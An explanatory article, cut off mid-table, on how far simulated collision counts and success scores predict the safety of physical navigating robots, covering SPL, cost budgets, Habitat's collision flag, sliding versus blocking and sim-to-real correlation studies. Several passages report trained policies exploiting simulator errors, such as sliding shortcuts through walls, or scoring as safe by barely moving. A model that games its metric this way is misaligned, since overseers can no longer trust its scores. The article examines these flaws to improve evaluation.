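# How well simulated collision counts predict the safety of real navigating robots

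## Testing robot navigation in simulation: the basic terms

A navigating robot finds its own way to a goal. Examples include warehouse vehicles, pavement delivery robots, drones and self-driving cars. Its makers usually test it first in a simulator, a program that computes what the robot's sensors would pick up and how its body would move, and they often report safety as the number of simulated collisions. A low number is reassuring only if it is related to how the physical robot behaves around real walls and people. The strength of that relation depends on the robot, the simulator and what someone wants to use the number for.

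### One lobby crossing

Suppose a delivery robot, half a metre wide, has to carry a parcel across an office lobby from the entrance to the lifts. It has a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects in view, and a way to estimate its own position. Several times a second, a program called the policy uses this information to issue a movement command. Developers now often use a neural network as the policy and train it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward for doing well. The spot in front of the lifts is the goal. One attempt to reach it is an episode, which ends in success, in failure or at a time limit.

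In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) used LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot. Their navigation policies received a camera or depth image, the robot's position and heading, and the distance and direction of the goal. At each step, a policy could move the robot forward 0.25 metres, turn it 30 degrees left or right, or stop. An episode succeeded if the policy chose "stop" within 0.2 metres of the goal and within 200 steps.

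The explicit stop follows a recommendation in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which reports a working group's consensus on how to score such tasks. Requiring it means a robot gets no credit for merely reaching its goal by chance. The paper also recommends measuring distance along the shortest passable route, because a robot 30 centimetres from the lifts may still have a long drive to reach them if there is a wall in between. By default, it recommends counting a stop within two body widths of the goal as close enough, which is one metre for the lobby robot.

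The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. It takes no account of the route, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a combined score, "success weighted by path length" or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. If the shortest way across the lobby is 20 metres and the robot drives 25, that episode scores 0.8. If half of all episodes succeed and the robot drives twice the shortest distance in each of those, the SPL is 0.25. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL ignores time, so pausing or pivoting on the spot doesn't lower the score, and that it favours tight turns around obstacles.

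The formula does not include collisions. Anderson and colleagues list contact with obstacles as an optional measure that researchers might also report. Whether the success rate reflects collisions depends on each study's rules. Kadian and colleagues ended an episode only after 40 collisions, to protect the robot, so a LoCoBot could bump into a wall several times and still succeed. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) tested a warehouse robot called the iw.hub and ended a trial as a failure at the first collision. Under the iw.hub rule, a 90% success rate would mean that at most 10% of trials involved a collision, whereas under the LoCoBot rule any number of the successful trials could also have involved collisions.

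### Why the tests run on a computer

The most obvious reason to test in simulation is speed. Kadian and colleagues spent 40.5 hours driving a robot around a room, with a person watching throughout, to collect results that the simulator produced in under a minute. Simulation also avoids the wages and hardware wear of those hours, and a simulated crash breaks nothing. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) add in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulated tests are repeatable, because a simulator can restore exactly the same starting conditions any number of times, which is impossible in a physical lobby.

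The speed of simulation matters more for safety than for most other questions, because collisions should be rare. A LoCoBot episode took about six minutes. At that pace, a robot that collides once in a thousand episodes would have to drive for around a hundred hours, on average, to collide once.

Every simulator only approximates the real world. It leaves out details such as a drop in battery voltage or a slippery patch of floor, and it models contact between bodies crudely. Training can make this worse because, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, a policy may earn its reward in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors.

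### Cost and budget

If training uses only a reward, collisions have to be included in it as a penalty. Suppose the lobby robot earns 10 points for reaching the lifts and loses 1 for each collision. A policy that arrives after three collisions scores 7, and one that never leaves the entrance scores 0, so training favours the first. With a penalty of 5, the first policy scores −5, so training favours staying put. In both cases the designer has set a safety standard, but only implicitly, through the number of collisions that a successful trip can offset.

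Researchers in "safe reinforcement learning" therefore keep a separate quantity, the cost. In the simple navigation example in *ActSafe* (2024), the reward grows as the robot nears its target and each collision with an obstacle adds a cost of 1. If c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at successive time steps, the expected cost of a policy is

C(policy) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over many episodes and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. In reporting results, experimenters often drop the discount and use the plain sum. The usual requirement is then

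C(policy) ≤ d

and training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet it. The number d is the budget.

The experimenter chooses the budget d. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe in *CRAX*, a fast simulated benchmark for such methods, if its average cost per episode stays below 25. They also try budgets of 15 and 35. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 20 on Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated tasks that OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced. Each unsafe step in that experiment costs 1, so an episode with twenty unsafe steps is still within budget. Allowing unsafe steps fits poorly with the motivation for this research. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, start from the idea that robots working with people should never injure them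 while learning.

In a results table, "safe" means that a policy's mean cost stayed within the budget. On two of the eight tasks at CRAX's easiest level, a training method that ignores cost came in under the budget, so the budget there was loose and meeting it shows little about the method. The mean can also hide rare episodes with a high cost. A policy with zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth has a mean cost of 20, and passes. Cost need not come from collisions, either. Depending on the task, CRAX also adds cost when the robot breaks a speed limit, leaves a permitted area or enters a hazard zone, sometimes in proportion to how deep it goes. The same cost in two tasks may therefore reflect quite different behaviour.

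### Three meanings of "simulation predicts reality"

The claim that a simulator predicts real collisions may mean that it correctly ranks policies from safest to most dangerous, or that it gives the right collision rate for each policy. It may instead mean that the simulator predicts the results of individual tests, so that if the simulated robot crosses a lobby with a particular arrangement of chairs without a collision, the physical robot will too.

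These claims come apart easily. Here are invented results for three lobby policies:

| Policy | Simulated collisions per 100 crossings | Real collisions per 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 15 |
| C | 9 | 31 |

The three policies rank in the same order in simulation and in reality. The correlation between the two columns, a measure that reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, is 0.99. But the real collision rates are three to four times as high as the simulated ones. A developer choosing which policy to keep working on can use the simulated rates as they are. A building owner who will accept at most 10 collisions per 100 crossings can't, because all three policies meet that limit in simulation but only policy A meets it in reality.

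A simulator can also match the real collision rate and still be wrong about individual tests. Suppose policy D collides in 5 of 100 simulated crossings and in 5 of the same 100 crossings on the real floor, but never in the same crossing. The rates are equal and the verdicts agree on 90 of the 100 crossings, yet the simulator missed every real collision. Each of those five crossings is a false pass, a test that is safe in simulation but unsafe on the physical robot.

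If a simulator's verdict is right on every test, its rates for those tests are also right, and exactly right rates rank the policies correctly. Approximately right rates may rank them incorrectly if the policies have similar real rates.

Recent studies of robot arms show the same pattern as the invented table, though they measure success at handling objects, not collisions. In one *SimFoundry* (2026) task, storing a marker, three policies succeeded 48%, 60% and 32% of the time in reality and 4%, 20% and 0% in simulation. The ranking was the same, but the simulated rates were much lower. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found that simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons but missed the success rates by an average of 31 percentage points. It treats these results as "distinct outcomes", neither of which can substitute for the other. The direction of the error also varies.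 In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success, again with the ranking preserved, so no standard correction will carry over from one simulator to the next.

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, measured all three kinds of agreement on a cheap tabletop arm. Five policies each attempted 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and then the same 45 on a real table. The policies ranked in the same order in both, but simulation overstated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. On single arrangements, simulation and reality gave the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. Hickok's figures add up to 126 simulated successes, 57 of which were failures on the real arm. So although the simulator ranked the policies correctly, its successes held in reality only slightly more than half the time. One cause was that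 the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and the arm kept knocking it out of place.

Simulated rankings can also be unreliable, as Abi Hana and colleagues found with a navigating robot. They ran three policies through a course of parked robots and trolleys, both in the real facility and in a replica, which is a simulated copy of that facility. The policies reached the goal in 51.3%, 72.0% and 71.0% of trials in the replica, and in 6.7%, 54.8% and 83.3% of about 30 trials each on the real floor. They caution that the simulated and real percentages are not directly comparable, because they could reproduce object positions only approximately, but they regard the order of the policies as comparable. The same policy was weakest in both settings, but the replica results did not separate the other two, which were 28 points apart on the real floor.

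### Fidelity and predictivity

A simulator's fidelity is easy to confuse with its predictivity. Fidelity is how closely the simulator reproduces the sensors, motion, surroundings and people of the real setting. Predictivity is how well its results forecast real results, whether or not it looks realistic. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly distinguish the "reality gap", a difference between two environments, from the "performance gap", a difference in how one policy performs in each of them. They hold that closing the reality gap completely is neither feasible nor necessary, since a policy may be robust to the differences that remain. Kadian and colleagues go further and say that researchers should judge a simulator primarily by its predictivity, by which they mean how likely a method that beats another in simulation is to beat it on the robot.

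Both properties depend on the conditions being simulated. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) illustrates this with the formula y = x, which is an excellent model of y = sin(x) near zero and a terrible one further out. Its fidelity therefore can't be stated without specifying a range of x. Similarly, a simulated lobby may be faithful for a robot moving at walking pace through an empty room but useless for testing it in a lunchtime crowd.

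A simulator can have fidelity without much predictivity. A simulated lobby might look perfect, while the program lets the robot slide along a wall after touching it, where the real machine would stop. Policies would then learn shortcuts that do not exist in the real building, as Kadian and colleagues found with theirs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that *WorldArena*, a benchmark for neural networks that generate the video a robot would see, found only a weak to moderate correlation between visual quality and usefulness for robot tasks.

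A simulator can also have predictivity without fidelity. For a robot that navigates by laser, a simulated lobby of plain grey boxes could be enough to distinguish careful policies from reckless ones. Even consistent error can be informative. Taylor and colleagues compare a model that predicts coin tosses correctly half the time with one that is right only 20% of the time. Only the second is useful, because anyone who knows its record can bet against it and win 80% of the time. A simulator that always reported a third of the true collision rate would be just as easy to correct, provided tests on real robots had shown that the factor was constant.

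Still, a small study gives fair evidence that more realistic simulations can better predict real robot scores. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the same five robot tasks twice from the same photographs and video, once with a default open-source recipe and once with their own pipeline, which adds correct scale and hand-set physical properties. Over ten combinations of task and policy, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.51 for the default version and 0.90 for theirs. However, they were testing their own product, and they changed geometry, physics and scenery together, so we can't tell which of these changes raised the correlation.

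How closely a simulation must match reality depends on the decision it informs. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) adopts a principle from the formal accreditation of simulators, in which an assessor certifies that fidelity is sufficient for a declared use rather than asking for as much realism as possible. For collision counts, this means stating whether the count will be used to choose between policies, to estimate how often one of them will hit something, or to approve a particular robot for a particular lobby.

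## How simulators detect and count collisions

A simulator records collisions according to a rule its programmers chose. It may record one when the robot moves less far than commanded, when two solid bodies touch, or when the robot is inside a zone defined only by coordinates. Counts from different simulators can therefore measure different things. Even within one simulator, changing a single setting can change both the collision count and the success rate.

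### Habitat's navigation mesh

Habitat, the simulator in which Kadian and colleagues tested their LoCoBot policies, is an open-source program from Meta that moves a robot through 3D scans of real buildings. For this kind of movement, it uses a navigation mesh instead of calculating forces between the robot and the walls. The mesh is a map, made of flat polygons, of the places where the robot's centre can be without its body overlapping an obstacle. Habitat models the robot as an upright cylinder, so the mesh stops short of every wall by the cylinder's radius.

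The size of the cylinder affects the collision count. Kadian and colleagues increased its radius from 0.1 metres, the value in an earlier navigation challenge, to 0.175 metres to match LoCoBot. The narrower cylinder fits through a 30-centimetre gap between two cabinets, but the wider one does not. In *EA-Nav*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also account for the robot's dimensions, using maps built from depth images. They enlarge each obstacle on the map, then check paths against the enlarged obstacles.

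When a policy commands a forward move, Habitat works out the target position and passes it through a filter, which returns a position that the mesh allows. The program then compares the commanded distance with the distance that the filter left. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, write the resulting collision flag as

κ = 1 if ‖p′ − p‖² + 10⁻⁵ < ‖p* − p‖², and κ = 0 otherwise

where p is the starting position, p* the commanded position and p′ the position after the filter, all in metres. The small constant leaves room for rounding. With a forward step of 0.25 metres, the flag goes up once the filter shortens the step by more than about 0.02 millimetres, so almost any shortening counts. The test compares distances, not end points, because the filter sometimes moves an end point when nothing has collided. A comment in the source code, copied in Gemfury's *object controls*,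 gives climbing stairs as an example.

The flag misses some collisions. Only a forward move can set it, because the simulated robot is a cylinder, which takes up the same space whichever way it faces. The flag would therefore miss a collision if a rectangular delivery robot clipped a chair leg while turning. It also misses collisions with people or trolleys that are not in the mesh. According to Meta's *habitat_sim / simulator.py*, part of Habitat's source code, the program recomputes the mesh if the stored one does not fit the robot's size, and the recomputed mesh does not include static objects. If the program can neither find nor compute a mesh, it logs a warning and continues without collision checks, so a robot could drive through walls and finish with a collision count of zero.

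### Sliding and blocking

When the filter rejects a target position, the simulator still has to place the robot somewhere. Suppose the robot is touching a straight wall at (0, 0), and the policy commands a 0.25-metre step that would take it 0.20 metres along the wall and 0.15 metres into it. The target, (0.20, −0.15), is off the mesh.

With sliding, Habitat looks for the reachable point on the mesh that is closest to the target, as AI Habitat's *habitat_sim.nav.PathFinder class* describes. Here that point is (0.20, 0). The robot keeps the part of the move that runs along the wall and loses the part that runs into it. For a robot already touching a straight wall, the update is

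p′ = p + [(p* − p) · u] u

where u is an arrow of length 1 pointing along the wall, and the dot product picks out how much of the commanded move runs in that direction. PathEngine, a pathfinding library, calculates sliding in the same way, with a small correction in case rounding leaves the result behind the wall.

With blocking, the simulator rejects the forward move and the robot stays at or very near its starting point, so p′ = p.

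The simulator flags a collision in both cases, because the robot moved 0.20 metres or not at all instead of the commanded 0.25. But if the policy repeats the command five times, the sliding robot ends up a metre further along the wall, perhaps past its end and heading to the goal, while the blocked robot is still at (0, 0). The sliding robot then has a much better chance of finishing the episode, even though both robots have five collision steps.

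Blocking is closer to what LoCoBot does, because the robot's bump sensors force it to stop on contact. But sliding is common. Kadian and colleagues found it on by default in two other simulators, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and prevalent in simulators built on physics or game engines, where it gives human players smooth control. They also found that sliding distorts path length, because Habitat measures each step as a straight line from start to finish, even when the robot slid around a corner and the line cuts through the wall. Sliding can therefore improve a policy's SPL, and policies trained with sliding learn to exploit it.

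### Inferring contact from a failure to move

Some programs do not have access to the simulator's flag and infer contact from the robot's position. If the policy commanded a forward move and the robot hardly moved, the program assumes that it hit something. Pham and colleagues reproduce this proxy with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ metres:

proxy = 1 if the command was "forward" and ‖p_next − p‖ < 0.0001 m, and 0 otherwise

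On a 0.25-metre step, the flag registers a collision if the robot moves less than about 249.98 millimetres, while the proxy requires it to move less than 0.1 millimetres. Sliding produces steps between these limits, which count as collisions under the flag but not under the proxy. A straight wall would stop the robot from sliding only if the robot faced it within about 0.02 degrees of head-on. The robot is more likely to stop because it gets wedged in a corner.

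In a 200-step episode, a robot might press against a wall for five consecutive steps and later touch two pieces of furniture for one step each. The flag would mark 7 collision steps. These form 3 collision events, because an event is an unbroken run of collision steps. The episode would add 1 to a tally of episodes with any collision. If the robot slid along the obstacle each time, the proxy would record 0 collision steps and 0 events, and the episode would count as collision-free.

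The proxy is still useful for detecting a stuck robot. Pham and colleagues use it this way, recording a "stuck event" after five forward commands in a row with no movement.

### Contact in a physics engine

A physics engine gives objects mass and solid shapes, moves them in very short substeps, and checks where their surfaces meet. This is closer to the everyday meaning of a collision than a shortened move on a mesh, and it covers loose objects that the robot can push. But it also detects contacts that nobody would call collisions. An object resting on another has several active contact points, according to AI Habitat's *habitat_sim.simulator.Simulator*. A count of contact points would include a mug standing on a table and the robot's own wheels on the floor.

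Whoever sets up a simulation has to decide which contacts to leave out of the collision count. The *max_collision* rule in BEHAVIOR, Stanford's benchmark of simulated household tasks, does not count contact with the floor. By default, it also ignores contact between two parts of the same robot, and it ends an episode only after more than 500 collisions, compared with 40 in the LoCoBot tests.

Habitat's list of contact points covers only the most recent substep. If an experimenter reads the list once per command and each command takes many substeps, a brief collision early in the move may not appear on the list.

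### Costs for touching and for trespassing

Safety Gym uses a physics engine, but much of its cost, the signal it uses to measure unsafe behavior, doesn't depend on physical contact. Ray and colleagues built its tasks from several kinds of unsafe element. Pillars are fixed obstacles, vases are small fragile blocks, and "gremlins" are objects that move around. Buttons add cost if the robot presses the wrong one. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, and they add cost for every time step it spends inside.

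The benchmark tasks combine all unsafe events in a time step into a single cost, which is 1 if any occurred and 0 if not. Touching a vase while standing in a hazard therefore counts the same as standing in the hazard alone.

Some physical contact doesn't add to a robot's cost. In the easier version of the "Goal" task, the robot must avoid hazards on its way to a target, but hitting the one vase in the scene adds no cost. The same is true of the pillar in the easier "Push" task. In either task, a robot could have a cost of zero after driving into a solid object, or a cost of 50 without touching anything.

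Adding a penalty of 1 for each step in a hazard also makes the total depend on the robot's speed. If a hazard is 0.6 metres across, a robot that moves 2 centimetres per step takes 30 steps to cross it and gets a penalty of 30, while a robot moving twice as fast gets 15. If the hazard represents a patch of wet floor, the faster crossing is unlikely to be safer.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym after its underlying software stopped receiving updates. It kept the pillars, vases, hazards and gremlins and added more rules that a robot can break without hitting anything. In the "Circle" tasks, each step outside a boundary adds to the robot's violation score, although the robot can cross the boundary freely. In the velocity tasks, each step above a speed limit adds 1. As in CRAX, the total is not a collision count, and readers can't separate collisions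 from other violations when a paper reports only the total.

### VLN-SAFE: how much the choices matter

Pham and colleagues measured how the flag, the proxy and the sliding setting affected the same policies. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, tests vision-and-language navigation, in which a robot follows a written instruction such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". An episode succeeds if the policy stops within 3 metres of the goal, measured along the shortest passable route, and within 500 actions. Researchers usually score such policies on success, path efficiency and closeness to a reference route, none of which includes collisions.

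They took six published policies and ran them, without retraining, on 1,839 episodes of R2R-CE, a standard set of instructions in scanned buildings. CMA and Seq2Seq are baselines from 2020. StreamVLN and OmniNav are large neural networks that turn images and text into movements, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 plan over a graph of places. Each policy ran the same episodes twice, once with sliding and once with blocking. All figures are percentages:

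| Policy | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking | Contact episodes the proxy missed, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 87.6 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 77.7 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 31.8 | 85.0 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 17.6 | 80.3 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 23.3 | 83.9 |
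| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | 41.5 | 20.9 | 85.4 |

With sliding enabled, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included at least one collision step. The first contact typically came 32% to 46% of the way through the episode, and ETP-R1's successful episodes with contact averaged five collision steps. The share of successes with contact was similar for the 2020 policies and the recent ones, despite their very different success rates. The exception was OmniNav, which had the highest figure for both. On RxR-CE, a second set of instructions with longer routes and a different simulated body, the share was 78.3% for ETPNav and 79.1% for ETP-R1.

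Switching from sliding to blocking lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav fell from first of the six to third. Published success rates therefore depend heavily on this setting, yet only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state which one they used. The default is easy to overlook. In the task settings copied in uithub's *WS MGMap*, the code of one navigation project, a single line switches sliding on.

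Blocking is harder on the robot than sliding, but for five of the six policies in the table it lowered the share of successful episodes that included contact. This is because contact under blocking tends to end in failure, which removes those episodes from the successes. Depending on the policy, 44% to 91% of the episodes that succeeded with contact under sliding failed under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of those that succeeded without contact. Over all episodes, contact rose from 4.0–8.0% of steps with sliding to 13.9–62.4% with blocking. A safety figure computed only on successful episodes can therefore improve even when the robot spends far more of its time in contact with obstacles.

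With sliding, the proxy missed the contact in 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes that had any. For ETP-R1, it would put the share of successes with contact at 6.4%, compared with 41.7% using the flag. When two papers report very different numbers of collisions, the first thing to check is whether they detected collisions in the same way.

Pham and colleagues state that their flag records only that the mesh shortened a move, not force, speed or damage, and that it doesn't cover moving people or objects absent from the mesh. They ran none of their tests on a physical robot. Their figures are good evidence of how much the choice of setting and detection rule matters in Habitat, but they don't give a collision rate for any real robot.

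### Steps and events can move in opposite directions

The same paper includes a "guard", a small program between the policy and the simulator that blocks forward moves it predicts will end in a collision. To design it, Pham and colleagues tested which signals predict a collision within the next three steps. They scored each signal on a scale where 1 means it separates risky moments from safe ones perfectly and 0.5 is no better than chance. On R2R-CE, the policies' own confidence scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.67 on this scale. Distances from a depth camera scored 0.76 to 0.83, and a record of places where the robot had already failed to move scored 0.86 to 0.98.

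The guard blocks a forward move if the depth image shows less than 5 centimetres of clearance at the end of the move, or if the robot has already tried the same move from the same place and stalled. After blocking a move, the guard looks for a clear direction up to 90 degrees to either side, turns the robot that way, moves it forward one step if the way is still clear, and returns control to the policy.

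With blocking, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the collision steps for the five policies tested on R2R-CE and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Most of the gain came from freeing robots that would otherwise have pushed against one obstacle until time ran out. With sliding, where robots rarely get stuck, success rates stayed about the same, and the rates of collision-free success rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

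Blocking reduced collision steps for OmniNav and CMA but increased their collision events. OmniNav's collision steps fell from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, while its events rose from 3.4 to 6.3. CMA went from about 300 collision steps per episode to 6, and from 3.6 events to 5.8. The guard had broken long presses into several short contacts, in which the robot touches the wall, turns, steps forward and touches it again a little further on. Between 51% and 71% of the remaining events came within 12 actions of another. When Pham and colleagues merged these neighbouring events, the number of events fell below the unguarded count for every policy. That supports their reading that the rise is mostly an effect of how events are counted, although the merged total depends on their choice of a 12-action gap.

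They also ran ETP-R1 with each half of the guard alone, under blocking:

| Version | Collision steps per episode | Collision events per episode | Episodes that succeed without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 18.1 | 2.60 | 29.1% |
| Memory of stalls only | 4.4 | 3.51 | 29.1% |
| Depth check only | 13.2 | 2.05 | 39.2% |
| Full guard | 3.2 | 2.65 | 39.2% |

The memory of stalls removes three quarters of the collision steps, so by that measure it is much more useful than the depth check. However, it increases the number of collision events and doesn't change the number of clean successes. Each of these results is correct for its unit. The memory only works after a first touch, so it shortens contacts without preventing any, while the depth check prevents some contacts altogether. The relevant unit depends on the setting. In a room full of vases, it is events or clean successes, because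 a vase breaks at the first touch. If the concern is that a robot will lean on a door until its motor overheats, it is collision steps.

A count of collision steps also depends on how long each step lasts. If a robot leans on a door for two seconds, a simulator running at 10 steps per second records 20 collision steps, and one running at 20 steps per second records 40. Both record one collision event.

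### Collisions per what?

Collision totals are hard to compare between tests of different lengths, so researchers usually divide them by another quantity. That quantity varies, so "collision rate" can mean several different fractions. *TANGO* (2026), a study of a walking humanoid robot, uses the term for the share of episodes with at least one collision, and also gives the mean number of collisions per trial for its real-world tests. *MUSON* (2025) uses it for the share of proposed actions that human evaluators, looking at the scene and the action, judge would lead to a collision, so no robot has to move. *PixelNav* (2025) reports collisions per run, and separates those in which the camera could see the obstacle at impact from those in which it could not, for instance because the robot's base hit an obstacle that had already left the view.

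A hypothetical example shows the effect of the divisor. Four robots each attempt a 20-metre lobby crossing 100 times, with a limit of 200 seconds per attempt and one command per second. Each collision lasts a single step.

| Robot | Crossings completed | Collisions in total | Per episode | Per 1,000 steps | Per kilometre | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: 20 m at 0.5 m/s | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |
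| Slow: 20 m at 0.125 m/s | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Roundabout: 80 m at 0.5 m/s | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Halting: 5 m, then stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three robots do the same job and have the same number of collisions. Per hour or per step, the slow robot looks four times as safe as the direct one because it takes four times as long. Dividing by distance instead removes that advantage, but it makes the robot that drives loops around the empty middle of the lobby look safer because it travels farther.

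Dividing by episodes treats the three robots alike, as long as they all finish. With a time limit of 100 seconds, the slow robot would get only 12.5 metres across the floor. If all the trolleys stood near the lifts, it would never reach them, and its collision rate would be zero both per episode and per kilometre. The halting robot gets a perfect score of zero in every column without making a delivery. If it had never moved, its rate per kilometre would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero, but its other rates would still be zero.

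In Habitat, a step is one action rather than a fixed length of time. A policy that makes 80 forward moves with four collision steps has a collision rate of 5%. If it also makes 80 unnecessary turns on the spot, which cannot set the collision flag, the rate drops to 2.5%.

Ray and colleagues define "cost rate" as the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, so that they can compare training runs of unequal length. They acknowledge that a much longer run could "average away" a bad start, and that a policy whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as one whose cost is steady.

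Some robots in published results also look safe because they do almost nothing. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a four-legged robot has to reach a series of goals among many hazards and vases. Ji and colleagues trained it with a standard method that ignores cost, and it earned a reward of 42 with a cost of 123, far above the limit of 25. They also tried eight methods that take cost into account. All eight met the limit, seven of them with a cost of exactly zero, but their rewards were between 0.02 and 0.28. The reward in this task comes from approaching and reaching goals, so those robots made almost no progress. Ray and colleagues propose ranking any policy within the cost limit strictly above any policy that exceeds it, which would put all eight ahead of the robot that did the task.

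*PixelNav*'s tests do not count a freeze in front of an obstacle as a collision if the robot does not touch it, though an operator corrects the robot's path after either one. A policy could therefore lower its collision count by freezing instead of colliding, while needing as much human help as before.

One remedy is to count the episodes that reach the goal without contact and divide by all episodes, including the failures. A motionless robot then scores 0%, and slow or roundabout driving earns no credit. An episode with one light touch still counts the same as one with fifty, so Pham and colleagues recommend that researchers also report collision steps and events, and state whether the robot could slide. Counting only contact-free successes can change which policy ranks first. With sliding on, OmniNav has the highest success rate of the six policies in VLN-SAFE, at 67.5%, but only about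 29% of its episodes reach the goal without contact. That puts it fourth, behind ETP-R1 at 37.7%, StreamVLN at 34.4% and ETPNav at 34.0%.

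## Does simulation rank navigation systems correctly?

Even a carefully scored simulated ranking of policies is of little use to a developer unless it also holds on a physical robot. Kadian and colleagues tested this with LoCoBot, and later work on the question usually starts from their experiment.

### Nine policies in one room

Kadian and colleagues arranged tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre test room in three layouts, from easy to hard. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera in about ten minutes and used the scans to build replicas in Habitat. In each layout, the robot drove a circuit of five waypoints, which made five episodes. The starting positions, headings and goals were the same in the replica as in the room.

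Nine policies drove these circuits, all trained in Habitat on scans of 72 other buildings. Three received a colour image, three a depth image, and three a depth image that another network had estimated from a colour image. In each group, one policy had trained with sliding and perfectly accurate movement. The other two had trained with blocking and random movement errors, which were larger for one policy than for the other. The nine were meant to include both strong and weak policies.

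Each policy attempted every episode three times, giving 9 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 405 runs on the robot and 405 in the replica, 810 in all. A laser scanner on the robot tracked its position to within about 7 centimetres, less than the 20 centimetres allowed at the goal.

To compare the two halves, Kadian and colleagues proposed the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, or SRCC. Let sᵢ be the average score of policy i in simulation and rᵢ its average score on the robot. The SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists:

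SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies. A policy increases the numerator if it is better than average in both settings or worse than average in both, and decreases it if it is better in one and worse in the other. The coefficient can be calculated for any score, and Kadian and colleagues calculated it for the success rate and for SPL, which measures path efficiency.

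The researchers first used settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public contest held entirely in simulation. The SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. The nine policies form 36 pairs, and in nine of those pairs the policy with the higher SPL in the replica had the lower SPL in the real room. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in the replica, but their real success rates varied widely.

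### Shortcuts through the walls

Kadian and colleagues traced part of the mismatch to sliding, in which a simulated robot that hits an obstacle slides along it. Sliding was turned on in the challenge, and it let policies cut corners in a way that LoCoBot cannot, because LoCoBot stops on contact. Some recorded routes were even shorter than the shortest passable one. SPL gives no extra credit for this because it caps each episode's score at 1, but the distance saved can offset distance wasted elsewhere on the route.

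The published SPL values show how much the setting mattered for each policy:

| Input | Training | Robot | Replica, sliding | Replica, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Blocking, larger errors | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Blocking, larger errors | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth | Sliding | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Colour | Sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth | Blocking, smaller errors | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
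| Estimated depth | Sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Estimated depth | Blocking, smaller errors | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Colour | Blocking, larger errors | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | Blocking, smaller errors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With sliding on, the replica overstated SPL by an average of 0.16 for the three policies trained with sliding and 0.08 for the other six. This fits the explanation that the three had learned to use sliding as a shortcut, although they also differed from the rest in having trained without movement errors. On the robot, the three averaged 0.61 and the other six 0.55, so the exploit inflated simulated scores more than it harmed real driving. These results are milder than Kadian and colleagues' claim that such policies "fail disastrously in the real world".

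They then looked for the simulator settings that gave the highest SRCC, testing 22 combinations: sliding and blocking, each with eleven levels of random movement error. They didn't need to run the robot again, because changing the simulator doesn't affect the real scores. Blocking without movement error gave the best results. The SRCC rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. Since the challenge settings had no movement error either, the whole improvement came from switching sliding off.

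### How much nine policies can prove

A correlation over nine points is imprecise. The usual way to put a range on it is to convert r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

then go 1.96/√(n − 3) up and down from there, where n is the number of policies, and convert the two ends back. The rough 95% intervals are:

| Score | Sliding | Blocking |
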